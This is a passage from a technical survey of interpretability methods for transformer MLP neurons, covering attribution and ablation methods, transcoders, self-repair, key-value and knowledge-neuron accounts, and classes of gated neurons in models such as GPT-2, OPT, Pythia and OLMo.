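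Removing a channel from the gate's weight brought the neuron's activation close to zero on text that matched the channel, but barely changed it on other text. For writing weights, Avrahamy and colleagues inserted the weight vector into a prompt and had the model describe it. Removing a channel made its tokens appear 87 to 90 per cent less often in the description, while removing a different channel made them appear 14 to 24 per cent more often. This shows that the channels are fairly separate, but not that the neuron has these effects when the model processes ordinary text.

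ROTATE needs no text to find channels, and it processes a whole layer of Gemma-2-2B in about four hours on one graphics processor. The descriptions in these tests relied on text, however, because the model that wrote them was given each channel's top tokens and passages that matched the channel. ROTATE searches only for directions that line up with the vocabulary, so it is unsuited to neurons that track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence.

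### Attribution

Patching every neuron separately takes a lot of compute, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position and each would require its own run. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the result of each patch, all at once. The gradient for N is the rate at which the plural margin changes with a small change in N's activation.

Let a be N's activation on "The parents" and a′ its activation on "The parent". Three common estimates of what happens to the margin if a′ replaces a are:

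- Attribution patching: (a′ − a) × slope at a
- Integrated gradients: (a′ − a) × average slope between a′ and a
- Relevance patching (RelP): (a′ − a) × slope at a in a simplified model

If there is no second prompt, researchers often set a′ to zero. Attribution patching then reduces to activation times gradient, up to the sign.

RelP changes how the gradient passes through the model, following rules from an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization, and the sigmoid factor in Swish as constants. In a gated neuron, it also halves the gradient through each of the two readings. If a neuron multiplies p by q, activation times gradient without the halving gives pq for each, so the two contributions would add up to twice the product.

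The three estimates can differ a lot. Suppose N affects the plural margin only through a later Swish neuron, so that the margin is 3 − Swish(1 − a), where a is N's activation. If a is 3 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent", patching lowers the margin from 3.24 to 2.27.

| Method | Change in the plural margin |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (the true change) | −0.97 |
| Attribution patching | +0.27 |
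| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | −0.82 |
| RelP | −0.36 |

Attribution patching gets the sign wrong because Swish has a slightly negative slope at −2, where the later neuron's reading starts. RelP replaces that slope with sigmoid(−2), about 0.12, so its estimate has the right sign but is too small. Integrated gradients approach the true value as the number of steps grows, but each step requires another gradient calculation.

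In real models, RelP is often much more accurate than attribution patching. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. They tested only short template sentences with a known counterfactual, and RelP's rules have to be chosen for each architecture.

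In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, using subject–verb agreement, the behaviour in the claim about N. Circuits of the neurons with the highest RelP scores accounted for the behaviour better than circuits of the same size chosen using integrated gradients with ten steps. In the example above, by contrast, integrated gradients come closer to the true effect. To explain their result, Arora and colleagues point to the error from using few steps. Another possible reason is that even a perfect estimate for each neuron alone doesn't show what a group of neurons does together.

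### Interventions

A high attribution score for N is a reason to intervene on N directly. The simplest interventions are zero ablation and mean ablation. Zero can be far from a neuron's usual activation. If the activation is always around 5, for example, later layers may depend on the constant vector the neuron adds. Zero ablation removes that vector, which can disrupt behaviour unrelated to what the neuron detects.

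Mean ablation avoids this problem, but its result depends on the dataset. If half the subjects are plural, N's average is 1.5, so ablation removes half of its response to "The parents". If they are all plural, the average is 3 and ablation changes nothing, even though N is doing what the researcher suspected.

Activation patching is more specific because the two prompts can differ in just one respect. "The parents" and "The parent" differ in number, so a lower margin after patching is due to information about number rather than about verbs or sentence structure in general. A drop from 3.24 to 2.27 means that N contributes to the choice of a plural verb but does not determine it, since the model would still rank "are" higher.

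The test sentences matter as much as the intervention. After "The athlete that the managers like", the correct continuation is "does", although the last noun is plural. If N promotes "do" here, it probably responds to recent plural nouns rather than plural subjects. Simple openings such as "The parents" can't distinguish the two. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark that includes such relative clauses, and they measured results on 40 sentence pairs that they had not used to select the neurons.

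A contribution can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. To test whether a circuit C is sufficient, researchers ablate everything else. To test whether it is necessary, they ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact. The usual measures are:

faithfulness = (m(only C) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but C) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

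Here m is the average plural margin and "nothing" means all components under study are ablated. Suppose the margin is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness 0.1. Despite the name, the ideal completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to produce the behaviour.

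N alone would score poorly on both measures. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, it took about 200 neurons to bring faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0. Averaging can also hide a circuit's errors. If a circuit's margin is 8 on half of the sentences and 0 on the other half, while the full model's is always 4, the circuit's faithfulness is still 1.

All of these interventions require the researcher to know which components to change. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that carries the concept, and that direction may involve many neurons. The method rotates the activation vector, replaces one or more of the rotated coordinates with their values from a run on another input, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the swap changes the output as expected, here from "is" to "are". If the search finds such a direction and it lies mostly along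 N's axis, that supports the claim about N.

The search can find directions that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 2 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones, but has no effect on the verb. Neuron Q would promote plural verbs if it were active, but its activation is 0 on all these sentences. The coordinate along the direction halfway between the two neurons' axes differs between plural and singular sentences, because P does. Copying this coordinate from a plural sentence into a singular one raises both P and Q from 0 to 1, and Q changes the verb. The swap works, although neither neuron transmits the subject's number to the verb in ordinary text. Patching P and Q separately with their real activations would reveal this, because neither patch would change the verb.

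### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Another approach is to replace the whole MLP layer with something easier to interpret. A transcoder takes the layer's input x and tries to reproduce its output:

TC(x) = W_dec φ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

The nonlinear function φ is often ReLU or a variant. The formula is the same as for an ungated MLP layer, but with many more hidden units. For GPT-2 small, one widely used transcoder has 24,576 features, while the MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Training penalizes feature activity, so only a few features are active on any token. People or language models can label the features from the text that activates them.

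A transcoder feature writes only to the output of its own layer, while a cross-layer transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. If several layers in a row strengthen the same signal for plural verbs, one cross-layer feature can replace a chain of similar features.

An attribution graph shows how these features affect each other on one prompt. To build one, researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders and keep the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The only remaining nonlinearities are inside the features, so the direct effect of one feature on another's reading is a simple product:

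direct effect = source's activation × (source's writing vector · target's reading vector)

If a "plural subject" feature has an activation of 2 and its dot product with a "plural verb next" feature is 1.5, the first feature adds 3 to the second's reading. If an attention head carries the signal to another token, the writing vector first passes through the head's weights. The graph includes error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and researchers prune weak connections to make it readable.

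The graph may support the idea that the layer promotes plural verbs, but it contains no node for N. Each of its learned features can combine the effects of many neurons, and N can contribute to many features. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by building graphs of the neurons themselves, using RelP to calculate the connections.

A graph of transcoder features is only as reliable as the transcoders. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable the features are when a sentence is reworded. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change, and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either set. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the average overlap across layers fell to 0.54 for GPT-2's transcoders and 0.31 for Gemma 2 2B's. An overlap of 0.31 means that the two sets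 shared fewer than 10 of their 20 features. Some of this instability may come from the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases.

In Ladner and Althoff's most striking example, four features related to biology disappeared from the top eight after a supposedly trivial change to the wording of a request for instructions to "culture a sample". They found this case by searching the space between the activations of real paraphrases, so the activations that produced it may not belong to any actual sentence.

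They also prove a guarantee for individual layers. Given a box of possible inputs around a real one, their algorithm can certify a number δ such that no entry of the transcoder's output differs from the MLP layer's by more than δ anywhere in the box. Because δ may be larger than the true maximum difference, they also search for the input with the largest difference they can find, which gives a lower limit on that maximum. In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers, so the transcoders there do get worse, and the rise in δ is not only due to a looser proof.

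Retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders with this guarantee in mind lowered the certified error by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The guarantee covers one layer at a time, and the boxes are still too small to combine into a proof for the whole model. A small δ also doesn't show that the transcoder works like the layer it replaces, because two networks can compute the same output in different ways.

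### Self-repair

Ablation can underestimate a neuron's role because later layers compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose N raises the plural margin by 1, and a later neuron that reduces strong preferences for one verb lowers the margin by 0.7 in response. Ablating N removes both effects, so the margin falls by only 0.3.

Normalization can compensate for the removal of a neuron N even if no other neuron does. Suppose the final residual vector has a component of 3 in the direction of plural verbs, of which N contributed 1, and a component of 4 at right angles to it. The vector's length is 5, so the plural component is 3/5 = 0.6 of the length. Without N, the plural component is 2 and the length is about 4.47, which gives 0.45. The result would have been 0.4 if the length had stayed at 5, so the decrease in length offsets about a quarter of the loss.

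A small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a neuron doesn't matter, because later components and normalization can compensate for its removal. Ordinary ablation measures how much the model would lose without the neuron. To measure what the neuron contributes in the intact model, researchers can ablate it while holding later components and normalization divisors at their original values. The difference between the two effects is the self-repair.

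### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy causes a related problem. Suppose that N and another neuron, M, both respond to plural subjects, and that either one gives a plural margin of 1, as do both together. A circuit with only N or only M then has a faithfulness of 1, so a researcher who stops at the first faithful circuit will report N or M depending on where the search began. Testing completeness exposes the problem, because the margin is still 1 after ablating the reported circuit. A circuit with both neurons passes the faithfulness and completeness tests.

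The result can also depend on the type of intervention. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) looks for circuits in transformers that find formulas to fit data. For addition and multiplication, replacing activations with their averages produced only trivial circuits with no components, which the paper excluded. For other operations, it also replaced activations with those from other inputs, and it treats multiple circuits for the same operation as a class instead of choosing one.

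Even if the right neurons are known, several operations may fit their behaviour. If two features x and y are always 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1), xy and min(x, y) give the same results, but at x = y = 0.5 they give 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If a neuron N's activation depends on "the subject is plural" and "a verb comes next", we can tell which of the three operations N performs only by testing inputs on which these features are partly present or by examining N's reading weights.

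## What patterns do neurons detect, and what do they write in response?

Geva and colleagues describe a memory in which each neuron's key (its reading weight) matches some pattern in the text so far, and its value (its writing weight) favours the tokens likely to come next. For example, a key might match text about a period of time that ends in "a", and its value might favour "while", as in "they stayed for a while". They tested the claims about keys and values separately.

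### Keys and the text that matches them

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined ten randomly chosen neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers ran every sentence of the training text through the model and recorded each neuron's activation at every word. For each neuron, a graduate student then read the 25 passages with the highest activations and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student labelled a pattern "shallow" if it was something like a repeated word, and "semantic" if the passages shared a topic or meaning.

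| Layer | Pattern in the top passages | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The last word is "substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | Military subject, and the last word is "base" or "bases" | Both |
| 13 | The passage breaks off in the middle of a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7" | Semantic |
| 16 | Television shows | Semantic |

The students found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons, with an average of 3.6 per neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the passages. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. Geva and colleagues also ran a check that needed no annotators, in which they deleted one word from each of the top 50 passages for 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last word changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers, as we would expect if neurons there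 respond more to a passage's subject than to its last word.

The labels describe very little of each neuron's activity, though. The training text has over 100 million tokens, and the average neuron in this model is active on at least a tenth of them. For each neuron, the students therefore saw only 25 of roughly ten million activations, all among the strongest.

### Values and next tokens

Geva and colleagues tested the values by projecting each neuron's writing weights onto the vocabulary and comparing the top-ranked token with the word that followed the neuron's most activating passage. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5 per cent. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004 per cent of the time, but that baseline is too easy to beat. "The" alone makes up roughly 5 per cent of English text, so the match rate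 might be just as high if "the" were the top-ranked token for every neuron.

Better evidence comes from the 100 writing weights that put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the neuron's top 50 passages continued with that token. A neuron in layer 15 favoured "part", and 92 per cent of its top passages continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". Word frequency can't explain a match rate that high. For a layer-12 neuron that favoured "jail", the rate was only 4 per cent.

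An exact match is a strict test, since a writing weight could favour the right kind of word without ranking the actual next word first. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) therefore examined whether the tokens that a writing weight favours have anything in common. Annotators looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of ten writing weights per layer, in the same Wikipedia model and in GPT-2, and noted any concept that at least four tokens shared. For example, one writing weight in GPT-2 favours "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

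In the Wikipedia model, 55 per cent of the top tokens fitted a concept, compared with 23 per cent for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. So the writing weights carry meaning in terms of the vocabulary, but most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept that the annotators could name. The annotators may have missed some concepts because they had to interpret fragments of words without context. Projecting the output of a whole layer worked less well than projecting single writing weights. Excluding function words and punctuation, only 20 per cent of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 12 per cent in GPT-2 fitted a concept.

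A neuron that adds 0.7 to a token's score about doubles the token's probability relative to a token whose score it leaves unchanged, and one that subtracts 0.7 about halves it. A model could therefore bring a token to the top by promoting it or by suppressing its rivals. In 2022, Geva and colleagues examined the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, these neurons added 1.3 to its score on average, and the largest of the ten additions averaged 8.5. When a token lost first place, they added 0.1 to its score on average, so other tokens had mostly overtaken it. The Wikipedia model showed the same tendency more weakly, with averages near zero in both cases. In the last few layers of both models, some large contributions lowered the leading token's score.

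An intervention confirmed that some of these writing weights can change the text a model produces. The researchers picked ten in GPT-2 that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their neurons' activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment shows what the weights can do at a high, fixed activation, which may not resemble the model's normal operation.

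Both models are ungated, so the results may not carry over to gated models, whose neurons can also subtract their writing weights.

### Single tokens and word pieces

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for simpler patterns in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, which is clear-cut in OPT because it uses ReLU. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons were never active in 20 million tokens of varied text. The second half of the network had almost no such "dead" neurons. A "dead" neuron may still respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

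Some of the other neurons in the first half were token detectors. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations and it was active at least 95 per cent of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The tokens were usually variants of a single word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". OPT-66B had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 per cent of its 2.4 million neurons. No layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered largely different tokens, so together they covered over 10,000. Neurons that detected particular pairs and triples of tokens followed a similar pattern.

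Some neurons only identify the current token, whose embedding is already in the residual stream, but their writing weights suggest a use for them. A detector for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80 per cent of the token detectors wrote in a direction that lowers the scores of the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues take this to mean that the neurons serve to remove information about the current token before the model predicts the next one. A more ordinary possibility is that they stop the model from repeating a word. OPT uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score predictions, so projecting the writing weights onto those vectors can't distinguish between these explanations.

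Many words and phrases span more than one token. A tokenizer may split "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard" when no space comes before it, and "social security" is two tokens with a meaning that neither has alone. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing to look for neurons that combine such tokens. They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included 21 compound terms, and the probes had to distinguish each one from other word pairs that shared its first or second word.

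For every compound, they found individual neurons that separated it almost perfectly from those near misses. In a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those passages would have concluded that the neuron detects German.

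Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" but whose other phrases were mostly different. Their summed activation was higher on "social security" than on any other observed pair of tokens. This resembles the constructions for many ANDs in superposition, which work best when few features are present at once. Phrases meet that condition unusually well because only one two-token phrase can end at each position.

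The weights offer some indirect support. In the Pythia models, the combination of large reading weights and strongly negative biases, which would suit AND neurons, was concentrated in roughly the first quarter of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that joining tokens into larger units is a main function of the early layers. They showed that the information is present but did not trace how later layers use it in these cases.

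### Positions

Some neurons respond to a token's position, regardless of which token it is. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring the mutual information between a neuron's state (active or not) and the token's position in a text of 2,048 tokens. The measure is 0 if the neuron is equally likely to be active at every position. If it is always active in half of the positions and never in the others, the measure is log 2, or about 0.69. They counted a neuron as positional if the measure was above 0.05. A neuron that is active 66 per cent of the time in the first half of a text and 34 per cent in the second would just pass this low threshold. The clearest cases depended on position much more strongly and behaved the same way on Wikipedia, mathematics problems and program code.

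In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter OPT model, ten neurons each alternated between active and inactive over ranges of positions, with the ranges shifted from one neuron to the next. Together they covered the whole text, and none was redundant. Larger models had no alternating neurons and relied more on neurons that were always on or always off in some range. OPT adds position vectors to its token embeddings. A small model that Voita and colleagues trained without these vectors also developed position neurons, but not alternating ones.

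Architecture can change all of these results. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies normalization after each block instead of before it, had no dead neurons and no comparable concentration of token detectors.

### Languages, subjects and dialects

Gurnee and colleagues expected that properties of a whole passage would be more likely to have a dedicated neuron. Knowing that a text is in French helps with every prediction, so interference from other features would make many predictions worse. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and trained probes to identify its language, programming language or source. The neurons that best identified these properties were mostly in the middle layers. One responded to French, another to US patent documents, and a third to the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

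Setting one of these neurons to zero made predictions worse in the context it detects and barely affected them in other contexts. Removing a single neuron raised the average loss on French text by 8 per cent in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in the model with 6.9 billion. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so it may well spread the same function over more of them.

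Even these neurons matched their features less closely than the probes suggested. The French neuron also activated on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stopped activating inside comments. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score.

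All of this work starts from activations and therefore depends on which texts the researchers choose. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, instead finds such neurons almost entirely from the weights, in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The difficulty is that the attention weights, which determine what reaches a neuron from the surrounding text, themselves depend on that text. Gibson splits the weight that a head gives to an earlier token into simpler parts:

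attention weight = (position factor × content factor) / (sum of these products over all tokens so far)

In some heads, attention is spread over a long stretch of text and depends only weakly on which tokens are there. The sum in the denominator then averages over many tokens and stays fairly stable, much as the average height of a large crowd does. Gibson measures it once, on a single "calibration text", and treats it as a constant. For six such heads combined, the effect of the context on a neuron's reading becomes

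p₁c(t₁) + p₂c(t₂) + … + pₙc(tₙ)

where pᵢ depends only on position and c(t) is a fixed contribution for token t. The weights give c(t) for every token in the vocabulary, so we can list the words that push a neuron up or down without searching any text for them.

For neuron 704, the tokens with the highest contributions include "British", "favour", "centre" and "London", and those with the lowest include "color", "center", "defense" and "Texas". The neuron apparently distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Gibson found over a hundred neurons that are sensitive to context in this way, including some that were not active on the calibration text. The approximation misplaces only about 5 per cent of a head's attention, but it is less reliable for program code, which has few common function words. The search also kept the position and the current token ("the") fixed.

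The result complicates the view that lower layers detect shallow patterns and upper layers detect semantic ones. A first-layer neuron can track something as abstract as a dialect by adding up evidence from individual words. Gibson's method covers only what the neurons detect, and what they write in response remains an open question.

### Do individual neurons store facts?

If the memory account is right, a fact such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin" might be an entry in that memory. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for such entries in BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. They used 27,738 facts, with about nine phrasings of each. For every neuron at the position of the blank, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much its activation, compared with an activation of zero, adds to the correct answer's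 probability. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most phrasings of a fact and called them knowledge neurons.

The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. This number is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the answer's probability by a relative 29 per cent, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. If BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 50 per cent, zeroing the neurons would lower it to about 35 per cent, and "Dublin" would often still be the most likely answer.

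The suppression test is also partly circular, because the method selects neurons that should each lower the answer's probability when zeroed, and the test then confirms that zeroing them together lowers it.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on new text from the web. In text that mentioned both parts of the fact, with the answer blanked out, the neurons' average activation at the blank was 0.485. In text that was only required to mention the first part, with a random word blanked out, the average was 0.019. This test is less circular, but a neuron that is active whenever BERT is about to predict "Dublin", for any reason, would also pass it.

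*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same method also finds "knowledge neurons" for grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which BERT has to choose "those" over "that". The method identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word BERT preferred. By the standard that Dai and colleagues applied to facts, BERT would store grammatical number in two neurons. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but do not amount to knowledge.

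They also argue that editing a fact should change equivalent statements of it. If an edit makes a model output that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model should also output that Rome is the capital of Canada. If an edit changes its output about treating a toothache, its output about treating "tooth pain" should change too. They tested ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of an MLP layer, and it did poorly in both cases. This is good evidence that the edits change something narrower than a fact, but weaker evidence about where facts are stored, since a model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as separate entries, both in its MLP layers.

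Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated the attribution in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts and the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whereas neurons that stored facts should differ from one fact to the next. Setting a prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average, with a clear rise for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh argues that these neurons push the prediction towards function words such as "the", whatever the fact, so removing them makes the factual answer more likely.

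The rise is puzzling because setting a single neuron with a positive score to zero should lower the answer's probability. Setting all 20 to zero can raise it only if the neurons interact strongly or if the ranking ignored the sign of the scores. In either case, high scores are a poor guide to what neurons do as a group.

In a second experiment, Balogh added up the contributions of all the layer's neurons except 27 that seemed to have general functions, using 160 factual prompts. The correct answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. Most of these were phrases that the context nearly completes by itself, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". None of the 15 capitals ranked that high, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

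These results are evidence against the storage of facts in the last layer of one small model. The experiments didn't cover BERT or GPT-2's middle layers, and Balogh accepts that those middle layers may promote the right answer before the last layer adjusts the prediction. Factual recall usually takes several steps in different layers, so the last layer may be the wrong place to look. Still, no experiment here shows that a single neuron stores a fact. The knowledge neurons in BERT could just as well be neurons that help produce certain words.

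### Combinations, and outputs for later layers

The key-value account works best for neurons like the one that favours "part" after "owing in large". Even in the model Geva and colleagues developed it for, such neurons usually do not decide a layer's output by themselves. For 4,000 passages, they compared the top token of each layer's output with the top token of each neuron's writing weights in that layer. In every layer, the output's top token matched none of the 4,096 neurons' top tokens in at least 68 per cent of cases.

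The sum of several neurons' outputs can easily favour a token that no single neuron ranks first. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of "coffee" and 4 to "tea", while another adds 5 to "milk" and 4 to "tea". "Tea" wins with 8, although it was second for both. When a layer's top token did match that of one of its neurons, the token was a common function word in 60 per cent of cases, and the passage was shorter than five tokens in 43 per cent. Very common patterns may therefore have their own neuron, while most predictions need a combination.

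Layers combine in much the same way. An MLP layer's top token usually differs from the residual stream's top token before the layer's output is added, and in most cases adding the output leaves the residual stream's top token unchanged. When it does change, the new top token is rarely the MLP layer's and is more often a third one. Of 100 such changes at the last layer, 34 were to a related token, such as "later" to "earlier", and 66 were to a quite different one, such as "people" to "same".

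The account also assumes that each value favours certain next tokens. Match rates are near zero in layers 1 to 10, so there is little reason to believe this of lower layers, and Geva and colleagues suggest that those layers may write in a different space from the one the unembedding matrix reads. The strongest position neurons that Voita and colleagues found are a clearer exception, because they match no pattern in the text and their writing weights don't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens. A neuron that marks the 300th position, or joins "social" to "security", can be useful only through later blocks that read what it writes. Comparing its writing weight with the vocabulary helps little, so we have to compare it with the weights of those blocks to find out what the neuron does.

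## How is what a neuron writes related to what it reads?

We can also compare a neuron's writing weight with its own reading weights. This comparison doesn't require text or a vocabulary, so it also works in the early layers, where few writing weights favour recognizable tokens. The usual measure is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

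An ungated neuron has one such cosine, between its reading weight and its writing weight. Suppose its reading weight is the direction for "the next token is *review*". When that direction is present, the neuron strengthens it if the cosine is near 1, removes some of it if the cosine is near −1, and writes a different direction if the cosine is near 0. Elhage and colleagues suggested in passing that neurons with strongly negative cosines might delete information from the residual stream.

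### Six classes of gated neuron

A gated neuron has three weight vectors and therefore three cosines. Gerstner and Schütze use two of them to sort neurons into six classes, and treat any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero:

| Linear reading weight and writing weight | Gate and writing weight clearly aligned or opposed | Gate and writing weight near right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
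| Cosine below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Cosine in between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The sign of the cosine between the gate weight and the writing weight doesn't matter, because negating both the linear reading weight and the writing weight flips that sign without changing the neuron's behaviour.

An idealized neuron of each class shows what the names mean. Let R be the direction for "review", V the direction for "a verb comes next" and D some third direction, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Ignoring normalization, the last three columns give the vector that the neuron adds when the residual stream contains the stated amounts of R and V.

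| Class | Gate | Linear | Writes | R = 2, V = 1 | R = −2, V = 1 | R = 2, V = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | R | R | R | 3.52 R | 0.48 R | 3.52 R |
| Depletion | R | R | −R | −3.52 R | −0.48 R | −3.52 R |
| Conditional enrichment | V | R | R | 1.46 R | −1.46 R | −0.54 R |
| Conditional depletion | V | R | −R | −1.46 R | 1.46 R | 0.54 R |
| Proportional change | R | V | R | 1.76 R | −0.24 R | −1.76 R |
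| Orthogonal output | R | V | D | 1.76 D | −0.24 D | −1.76 D |

If a verb is likely, the conditional enrichment neuron amplifies the residual stream's existing signal for or against "review", and the conditional depletion neuron weakens it. The proportional change neuron's gate opens only when the residual stream has a signal for "review", and the neuron then promotes or suppresses the word depending on whether a verb is likely.

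Real neurons are less tidy. Gerstner and Schütze picked one example per class from OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. They number the layers from 0, so neuron 28.4737 is in the 29th layer. The shares in the table are calculated from their count of all 352,256 neurons in the model.

| Class | Example | Main token | Gate cosine (size) | Linear cosine | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
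| Enrichment | 28.4737 | review | 0.505 | 0.706 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | 28.9766 | well | 0.412 | 0.598 | 35% |
| Depletion | 31.9634 | again | 0.722 | −0.854 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | 29.10900 | these | 0.499 | −0.578 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | 30.10972 | when | 0.581 | −0.418 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | 29.4180 | there | 0.406 | 0.067 | 55% |

The "review" neuron is most active at the line break between an e-book's description and the word "Reviews". The "well" neuron is most active on "Oh", just before ", well". The "these" neuron promotes "these" when words like "today" and "nowadays" are expected but "these" is not, presumably because of the phrase "these days". The "when" neuron promotes "when" if the residual stream contains words about time but not "when" itself. The "there" neuron reads "here" and writes "there", and it is most active after "here or".

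The "these" neuron would count as depletion if its gate cosine were larger by 0.001, and the "review" neuron only just qualifies as enrichment, so the classes are best treated as regions of a continuous space. The examples are also far from typical, because Gerstner and Schütze looked only at neurons in each class that promote or suppress a small set of tokens, and for most classes chose the one with the highest kurtosis. Such neurons occur mainly in the last layers, so we can learn little from them about enrichment in layer 8.

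### From enrichment to depletion

Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosines for every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write in a direction they read, and so belong to one of the first five classes. The share rises to half in layers 7 to 11. Over 80 per cent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

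Two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so hardly any neuron would reach 0.5 if its input and output weights were unrelated.

In all 12 models, the median cosine between the linear reading weight and the writing weight is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In the last few layers, the neurons that write along a direction they read are often proportional change or depletion neurons. The details vary more between models, especially in the first layer. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68 per cent of the first layer, almost none of the next layers, and about 25 per cent of each of layers 11 to 17. OLMo-1B has unusually many conditional depletion neurons, peaking at 17 per cent in layer 9 of 16.

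Many neurons that miss the threshold show the same tendency more weakly. For orthogonal output neurons, the main cluster of cosines lies clearly above zero in most layers and below zero in the last few. It would lie around zero if these neurons wrote in directions unrelated to what they read.

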